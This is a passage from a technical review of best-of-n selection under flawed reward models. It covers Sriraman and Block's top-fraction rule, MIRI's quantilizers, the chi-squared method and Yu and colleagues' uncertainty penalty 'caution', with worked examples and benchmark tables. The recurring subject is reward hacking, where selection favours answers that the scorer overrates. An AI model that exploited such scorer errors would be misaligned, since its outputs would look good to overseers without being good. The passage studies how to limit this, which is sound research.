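The terms for limited search and for the scorer's errors contain M in place of the n in BoN's bound. Increasing n only shrinks the last term, so the guarantee never weakens. The proof follows the three parts above, but the final change of judge adds an error of M·ε_pw instead of n·ε_pw.

The 1/n comes from an exact formula. If ranks are uniform between 0 and 1, the j-th lowest of n has an average rank of j/(n+1). Averaging over the top k gives a proxy win rate of

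1 − (k+1)/(2(n+1)),

which approaches 1 − 1/(2M) as n grows. With M = 10 it is 0.909 at n = 10, 0.929 at n = 20 and 0.946 at n = 100, on the way to 0.95.

The guarantee is monotone in n, but the proxy win rate is not. When n goes from 10 to 11, rounding raises k from 1 to 2, and the proxy win rate drops from 0.909 to 0.875. Choosing n as a multiple of M avoids these drops.

Sriraman and Block also state that the practical rule is within 1/n of the ideal one in total variation, but this bound is too small. At n = M = 10, the practical rule is best-of-10, which returns an answer from outside the base model's top tenth 35% of the time, while the ideal rule never does. The win rates are much closer than the distributions because the effects of answers just below the cutoff and answers far above it partly cancel out in the win rate. The theorem relies only on the win rates, so this error does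 not affect it.

The cancellation depends on using the base model as the opponent. For benchmarks with an outside opponent, such as a stronger model, the term 1/n becomes √(M/n). With M = 10 and n = 1,000, that is 0.1 instead of 0.001. The other terms are multiplied by L, the largest ratio of any answer's probability under the opponent to its probability under the base model. For long texts from a different model, L could be extremely large. In a footnote about the 2025 paper, Sriraman and Block say that a limit of this kind on the comparison policy is unlikely to hold for long outputs.

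### The same proxy win rate with fewer bad answers

The top-fraction rule with M = 10 and many samples has a proxy win rate of 0.95. BoN with n = 19 has the same rate, since 19/20 = 0.95. A user who looked only at proxy win rates could not tell them apart.

On the invented prompt, the overrated answers are the base model's top 1% by score. The top-fraction rule returns one 10% of the time, ten times as often as the base model, and best-of-19 returns one 17% of the time. The expected true reward is 0.77 for the top-fraction rule and 0.71 for best-of-19.

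BoN concentrates probability at the very highest ranks, where its density ratio is close to 19, but it also sometimes returns a fairly poor answer. About 13% of best-of-19 answers come from outside the top tenth. The top-fraction rule weights the whole top tenth equally, so it reaches the same win rate while relying less on the ranks where this scorer is wrong.

The comparison at equal n is more lopsided once n is large:

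| n | Overrated answers, BoN | Overrated answers, top tenth | True reward, BoN | True reward, top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 18% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.77 |

The best M for this prompt is about 7, which gives a true reward of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for tuned BoN and 0.67 for softmax selection on the raw scores. Any M from 5 to 10 gives at least 0.77. But M = 50 does no better than a single base-model answer, and M = 100 returns only overrated answers. The guarantee for large n rules out such a collapse as n grows, but M needs tuning, as n did.

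Sampling evenly from the top fraction is a weakness when the scorer ranks the best answers accurately. With a perfect scorer, M = 10 limits the win rate to 0.95 however many answers the system draws, while best-of-100 reaches 0.99. Even sampling is also a weakness when the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, because a random pick from the top tenth ignores useful information in the scores. The rule also needs about 100 draws to reach a proxy win rate of 0.946, which BoN passes at n = 18. Sriraman and Block expect BoN to remain the dominant method wherever users do not need the guarantee to hold for every n.

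### The chi-squared method judged by win rate

The chi-squared method of the 2025 paper can do much worse than the top-fraction rule when win rate is the goal. Sriraman and Block prove that for any factor c, there is a case in which its regret at the best β is at least c times that of the top-fraction rule at the best M. Their construction has three kinds of answers, and these numbers fit it:

| Kind of answer | Share of base model's output | Proxy reward | True reward |
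|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | 9.9% | 0.05 | 1 |
| Overrated | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |

With M = 10, the top-fraction rule samples good and overrated answers in proportion to their shares, so it returns an overrated one 1% of the time. The chi-squared method weights each answer by how far its score exceeds a threshold. A threshold below 0 gives ordinary answers some weight, and one above 0 favours overrated answers over good ones even more. The best threshold is 0, but even then an overrated answer has 20 times the weight of a good one, so the method returns an overrated answer 17% of the time.

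The regret is about 0.01 for the top-fraction rule and 0.16 for the chi-squared method. BoN does best at an n of around 38, where its regret is about 0.045, so tuned BoN also beats the chi-squared method here.

The example depends on the spacing of the scores, which win rate ignores. If the chi-squared method used each answer's rank instead of its score, the good and overrated answers would have ranks of about 0.95 and 1.00, and the method could return overrated answers only 1.1% of the time. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to using raw scores when only the order matters, but a weak objection to the chi-squared penalty itself. A user could also notice that scores like these look heavy-tailed, because a good answer is 0.05 above an ordinary one and a rare bad answer is 1.00 above it.

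### Quantilizers

Sampling from the top fraction is an older idea in AI safety. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed software agents that do this and called them quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her work ahead of a 2016 workshop. Sriraman and Block do not cite her work and reach the same rule from a different starting point.

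Taylor was concerned with agents that maximise expected utility when their utility function leaves out something the operators care about. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might ignore whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction of a distribution γ, which might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. The utility function steers the agent towards useful actions, while γ keeps it from choosing bizarre ones. In the terms used here, γ is the base model, the utility function is the proxy reward, and a 0.1-quantilizer is the top-fraction rule with M = 10.

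According to MIRI, the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on γ, and the factor for a 0.01-quantilizer is 100. The reason fits in one line. For any cost c(y) that is never negative,

E_π[c] = E_{y∼π_ref}[(π(y)/π_ref(y))·c(y)] ≤ M·E_{y∼π_ref}[c].

The inequality holds for any scorer, whichever answers are harmful. If the base model writes a dangerous answer once in a million times, the rule returns one at most once in a hundred thousand. In the invented prompt, the rule returns overrated answers exactly as often as this limit allows.

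BoN satisfies the same inequality with n in place of M, but has a lower proxy win rate at the same limit. With a limit of 10, the rate is 0.909 for best-of-10 and 0.95 for a 0.1-quantilizer. MIRI reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies with a low cost in this sense. This is because filling up the highest-scoring answers first, as in the derivation above, gives the highest expected proxy reward possible with a density ratio of at most M.

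Taylor also discusses two weaknesses of quantilizers. Their protection depends on γ, so if the base model often gives harmful answers, even a small M gives a weak guarantee. They also do badly in repeated games. If an agent makes ten decisions, each with a limit of 10, a particular sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under γ. A system that selects at every step, like the simulated robots in the softmax tests, therefore has a much weaker guarantee than one that selects once among complete answers. MIRI mentions a third difficulty, with situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

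*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay on Taylor's paper, also made the link to language models before 2026. It describes sampling from a generative model under a suitable condition as a natural way to build a quantilizer. The top-fraction rule does this by conditioning on a proxy reward above a cutoff.

### Is best-of-n optimal?

Three groups have given answers that seem to conflict, but each compares BoN with something different:

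| Source | Goal | What is limited | Conclusion on BoN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gui and colleagues | Win rate under the proxy reward | KL divergence from the base model | Essentially optimal |
| Huang and colleagues | Expected true reward | Squared error of the scorer | Not optimal in general |
| Sriraman and Block | Win rate under the true reward | Share of wrong comparisons | Optimal up to a logarithm, with tuned n |

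Gui and colleagues' result is about efficiency and takes the scorer as given. At a proxy win rate of 0.95, best-of-19 has a KL divergence of 2.0 nats and the top-fraction rule has 2.3, so BoN is better by their standard. But BoN does worse on the invented prompt, because the harm there depends on the density ratio at the very top, which is nearly 19 for BoN and 10 for the top-fraction rule.

The 2025 and 2026 papers both allow for a faulty scorer, but their results differ because of rare, high-value answers. To prove that BoN falls short, Huang and colleagues use rewards that differ only on a small set of answers, which the base model rarely gives but which contribute a lot to the expected reward. These answers hardly change the win rate, so judging by win rate removes the cases in which BoN did badly.

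Both papers find that tuned BoN is optimal when answers are only right or wrong. Their conclusions differ only for graded quality, where the 2025 result applies if you trust the numerical reward and your scorer has a small squared error, and the 2026 result applies if you care only about which answer people would prefer. Neither paper supports the claim that BoN with an arbitrary large n is safe.

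Sriraman and Block support the top-fraction rule with proofs but report no experiments. There is indirect evidence from Gui, Shao and colleagues, who found a bad top eighth in six code-writing pairings. The scorer's errors there extended far beyond a thin slice at the top. With M = 8, the rule samples from the top eighth, so on the data used for their check it would have done worse than a single random answer.

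Limiting the density ratio cannot fix a scorer of that kind, since the limit applies equally to all high-scoring answers. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that their rule may be too conservative in practice, and suggest using the structure of models' learned representations to go beyond worst-case guarantees.

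## Lowering the scores the reward model is unsure of (April 2026)

Yu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) use information from inside the reward model to tell good high-scoring answers from overrated ones. Their method, caution, lowers the score of any candidate that looks unlike the base model's usual answers, then returns the candidate with the highest adjusted score.

### How caution works

Caution ranks the n candidates by

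r̂(y) − β·α(y),

where α(y) estimates how uncertain the score is and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0 this is plain BoN. Reduced scores of this kind are called lower confidence bounds. They come from reinforcement learning on fixed data, where an agent cannot try out new actions and should avoid those whose value the data leave unclear. If the penalty is large wherever r̂ is too high and close to zero for good answers, the answer with the highest reduced score really is good.

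α is hard to find because an ordinary reward model outputs one number per answer and no indication of its reliability. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, argue that such models have no principled notion of uncertainty and that a reward model should output a probability distribution over rewards. Another option is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. Yu and colleagues consider this too expensive, since a good reward model costs about as much to train as a base model. They also cite evidence that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

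Caution needs only one reward model, which stays unchanged:

1. Choose a layer of the reward model, the tenth in the main experiments. Its hidden state T(y) is the list of numbers that represents the prompt and the answer at that point in the network.
2. Have the base model answer a set of prompts. Nobody has to label the answers.
3. Train a second, smaller network, the predictor P, to reproduce T(y) on these answers.
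4. For each new candidate, compute α(y) = ‖P(y) − T(y)‖², the squared prediction error.
5. Subtract β·α(y) from the score and return the highest-scoring candidate.

The predictor should be accurate on answers like those in its training set and less accurate on others, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar answer. Scoring an answer already produces T(y), and the extra computation per candidate is about the same as for scoring it. The total grows in proportion to n. Jinnai and colleagues instead favour candidates that resemble the others in the batch, which means comparing every pair, so the computation for their rule grows with n².

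Reinforcement learning researchers used the same signal earlier, with the opposite sign. Agents that rarely receive a reward explore badly, so researchers gave them a "curiosity bonus" for reaching situations where a predictor made large errors. In random network distillation, a version from 2018, the predictor learns to match the output of a network with random weights, and its training continues on whatever the agent has seen. Caution uses the error as a penalty instead, and its predictor needs training only once, before the system goes into use.

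Earlier results conflict on whether prediction error detects unfamiliar inputs well enough to support pessimism. Yu and colleagues cite one negative and two positive results, all from outside language modelling. Their main change is to use the reward model's own features as the prediction target.

### A penalty on answers or on the distribution

The chi-squared method is also pessimistic, but it penalises the whole output distribution for moving away from the base model. Yu and colleagues say that this treats all unusual answers equally, whether or not the scorer is likely to be wrong about them. They therefore consider it too conservative in practice, because it blocks slightly unusual answers that are really better.

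The invented prompt shows how much a penalty on single answers could help. Suppose that α is 1 for the overrated 1% of answers and 0 for all others, and that β = 1. The penalty then lowers the overrated answers' score from 1 to 0. The expected true reward is about 0.82 at n = 10 and 0.90 at n = 256, compared with at most 0.78 for the top-fraction rule. More samples help again because the rule no longer has to spread its choice over the top tenth in case some of those answers are bad.

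But all of this gain comes from α. If α is the same for overrated and ordinary answers, caution reduces to BoN, and the true reward at n = 256 is 0.07. Sriraman and Block's lower bound also covers caution, since it holds for any selection rule. Caution can beat the worst case only when unfamiliar and overrated answers tend to be the same, which depends on the scorer and the base model.

### Results up to 512 samples

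The base model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and OASST supplied the proxy reward. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on the base model's answers to at most 5,000 GSM8K training questions. They tested it on three sets of questions with checkable answers: the GSM8K test set, MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. The number of samples, n, was 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. The table gives each rule's percentage of correct answers at its best n and at n = 512.

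| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone (BoN) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both (caution) | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution removes most of the decline. It is 9.6 points ahead of BoN at n = 512 and 3.3 points ahead when each rule uses its best n. Caution therefore beat a tuned BoN, which the chi-squared method did not do in its own tests. Yu and colleagues report relative gains of 4.2% and 15.5%, but the larger one compares caution at its best n with BoN at n = 512. With both at n = 512, the relative gain is about 13%. They also write that caution's accuracy rises steadily with n, but in the table it ends 1.5 points below its peak.

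Choosing by the uncertainty term alone, without the reward model's score, works almost as well as caution on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. This returns the candidate whose features the predictor reproduces best, which is roughly the most typical answer. On BigBench-Hard at n = 512, it is twice as accurate as caution, which also uses the score. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model relying on superficial patterns when problems are harder.

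The uncertainty intervals in the paper are mostly a point or less, but they come from three repeated runs on the same questions and leave out the variation between questions. For an accuracy near 12% on 500 problems, that variation gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the differences on MATH-500 are less certain than they look.

### Why the MATH and BigBench accuracies are so low

The GSM8K results are close to what others report for this base model, such as the 77.7% in NVIDIA's copy of the model's documentation. On MATH, however, the model usually scores several times higher than in the caution experiments. LLMBase's *Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B* page lists 48.9% on MATH-500, and DeepBenchmark's *Llama 3.2 3B Instruct* page lists 48% on MATH. Yu and colleagues attribute the low MATH scores to the difficulty of the problems, but those other tests used the same problems.

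The required answer format is a more likely cause. The prompt that Yu and colleagues show with their GSM8K examples requires the response to end with four hash signs and a number, and they describe no other prompt for MATH or BigBench-Hard. Many MATH answers are expressions, not plain numbers, and most BigBench-Hard answers are letters or words. If the checker looked for a number after the hash signs, it would have marked many correct answers wrong.

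Two details support this explanation. Commenting on GSM8K, Yu and colleagues say that most answers to easy problems contain the correct result but not all follow the format, and that the uncertainty term at least filters out the badly formatted ones. This makes sense only if format affects the grade. Also, many BigBench-Hard questions are multiple choice or yes-or-no, so random guessing would score far above 1.7%. Even a poor scorer could hardly do so badly unless the checker rejected most of the answers it picked. Other settings may also have contributed, such as the sampling temperature of 1.0 or the 1,024-token limit, which cuts off long answers.

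If format is the cause, the BigBench-Hard result measures something narrower than correct reasoning. The predictor was trained mostly on answers in the GSM8K format, so its error is probably smaller for answers that end the same way. Selecting by uncertainty alone would then return more answers the checker can read.

The GSM8K examples are consistent with this. For one question, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the required ending first of 1,000, and lowering uncertain scores moved it to 996th. For another, the same method raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. The unformatted answers in these cases were also wrong, so the method improved more than formatting. But discarding answers without the required ending and applying BoN to the rest would take much less computation, and Yu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

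### How strong the penalty was

Yu and colleagues rescaled the scores and the prediction errors to have mean zero and variance one before combining them. Their formula subtracts a multiple of the error, as above, but their plot labels show a weighted average, with weight λ on the uncertainty term and 1 − λ on the score. This is equivalent to β = λ/(1 − λ). The value of λ is 0.2 in the appendix text but 0.8 in the list of settings, and the main results match 0.8.

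They varied λ on GSM8K and repeated the test with a randomly initialised target network, as in random network distillation. Accuracies are again given for the best n and for n = 512.

| λ | Equivalent β | Caution, best n | Caution, n = 512 | Random target, best n | Random target, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.9 | 71.2 | 78.9 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 79.5 | 72.5 | 78.7 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 72.1 |
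| 0.6 | 1.5 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 78.1 | 74.9 |
| 1 | no score used | 81.3 | 79.8 | 77.0 | 72.9 |

The best λ depends on the task. On GSM8K, any value from 0.6 to 1 works well, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the method does not need delicate tuning. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, λ = 1 beat the combination, and finding that out requires answers whose true reward is known.

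The best setting, β = 4, is also very pessimistic. A candidate whose prediction error is one standard deviation higher than another's needs a score four standard deviations higher to beat it. The reward model's score mostly breaks ties between familiar answers, and adding it to the uncertainty term raises accuracy by only about one point.

With a random target, the penalty reduced the decline somewhat but lowered the peak at every λ. Yu and colleagues conclude that the target's features must be meaningful for the task, since random features cannot separate relevant differences between answers from irrelevant ones. Deeper layers of the reward model also worked better. Accuracy at the largest n rose from 77% with two layers to 84% with ten, but this test had only 100 problems, so each percentage point is one problem.

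Predictors that fit their training target more closely did worse. Those with the same structure as the reward model had a reconstruction error of 0.127 and reached 78.4% or 80.2% at n = 512, while simpler ones had errors of 0.242 to 0.281 and reached 81.3% to 82.2%. This is probably because an accurate predictor also reproduces the features of unusual answers, so its error no longer identifies them. Users therefore cannot choose a predictor by its training error and need true-reward data for this too.

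### The other selection rules as baselines

Yu and colleagues tested the chi-squared method, softmax selection and best-of-Poisson, but only on GSM8K and in an appendix. They report that caution resisted the decline best, and that combining it with any of the other three was about as stable as caution alone. The paper plots the results without giving numerical values or the β, T or μ used, so it is unclear whether caution beat well-tuned versions of these rules.

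The claim that the chi-squared method is too conservative rests more on the earlier results of Huang and colleagues, whose method barely did better than sampling a single answer in some pairings with OASST. Caution's comparison covers one base model and this same weak scorer. Two other small reward models also showed a rise and fall under BoN on GSM8K, but Yu and colleagues did not report results for caution with them. They also did not test a stronger scorer such as ARMO-RM, with which a heavy penalty might lower accuracy.

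### The theorem for linear rewards

Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats BoN in a simplified model, which they do not claim is realistic. It makes these assumptions:

- Each answer is a vector y of d numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero.
- The true reward is a weighted sum of these numbers and depends only on directions in a subspace V, whose dimension is much smaller than d.
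- The proxy reward is also a weighted sum. It agrees with the true reward inside V but has an extra component e outside it, which adds error.
- The target and the predictor are random at the start, and are either linear maps or networks with one hidden layer. The predictor trains only on vectors inside V, until it matches the target there.

Training on vectors inside V changes the predictor's weights only along V. In the other directions, the two networks keep different random weights, so the prediction error is roughly proportional to an answer's distance from V. The extra component e can raise an answer's score by at most ‖e‖ times that distance. A penalty with β slightly above ‖e‖ therefore cancels the largest possible overstatement, so the reduced score exceeds the true reward by at most a small error.

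Caution therefore falls short of the truly best of the n candidates by at most about β times the average distance of an answer from V, regardless of n. (The published constant is slightly too small when there is more than one direction outside V, but the argument still holds.) The true reward of the best candidate grows like √(2·log n), so the shortfall becomes a negligible fraction of that reward as n grows. BoN, by contrast, always loses the fraction 1 − 1/√(1 + s²), where s is the spread of the scorer's error divided by the spread of the true reward.

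The guarantee becomes useful only at very large n. Suppose there are ten directions outside V, every direction has variance one, and both e and the true reward's weights have length one. BoN then achieves 71% of the best possible reward. The bound on caution's shortfall is about 3.1, but the best of 512 candidates has a true reward of only 3.0, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at that n. It guarantees an advantage over BoN only above about 10²⁴ samples. Caution does better than its guarantee here. A direct numerical calculation gives it a true reward of about 2.4 at n = 512, against 2.15 for BoN.

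The theorem also does not cover the decline that caution is meant to prevent, because in its model the true reward under BoN never falls as n grows, for the same reason as with normally distributed noise. It assumes a random target, the version that did poorly in the tests. It covers predictors with a hidden layer, but both rewards are still linear, so it gives no guarantee for reward models whose errors depend on an answer in a more complicated way.

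### When fooling answers are typical

The assumption about the predictor's training data matters most. The theorem assumes the data come only from the region where the scorer is right, but in the experiments they come from the base model, which also produces the answers that fool the scorer. If the linear predictor were trained on the base model's answers, which vary in every direction, it would match the target everywhere. Its prediction error would be zero for all candidates, so caution would be the same as BoN.

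Real predictors are imperfect, so some signal remains, but it should be weakest for common errors. In the invented example, 1% of answers fool the scorer on every prompt, so a training set of 5,000 answers contains about fifty of them, possibly enough for the predictor to reproduce their features. Bad answers as common as those in the code-writing tasks of Gui, Shao and colleagues are familiar by any measure based on the base model's output, so lowering n would help more than lowering uncertain scores.

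A reward model's reliability depends on its training data, which may differ from the base model's output. Yu and colleagues use base-model answers as an easily obtained stand-in for that data, and say that reusing the prompts from the reward model's training would be ideal. If a base model usually writes in a style that the reward model has never seen, its answers will have small prediction errors even though their scores are unreliable.

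Penalizing uncertainty can also rule out a good answer because it is unusual, a fault Yu and colleagues find in distribution-level penalties. This does little harm on GSM8K, because the base model's typical answer is usually right. A short, original proof or an unexpected solution to a hard problem would need a far higher score than the other answers to be selected at β = 4. Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety and alignment tasks, but they tested only questions with a single correct answer.
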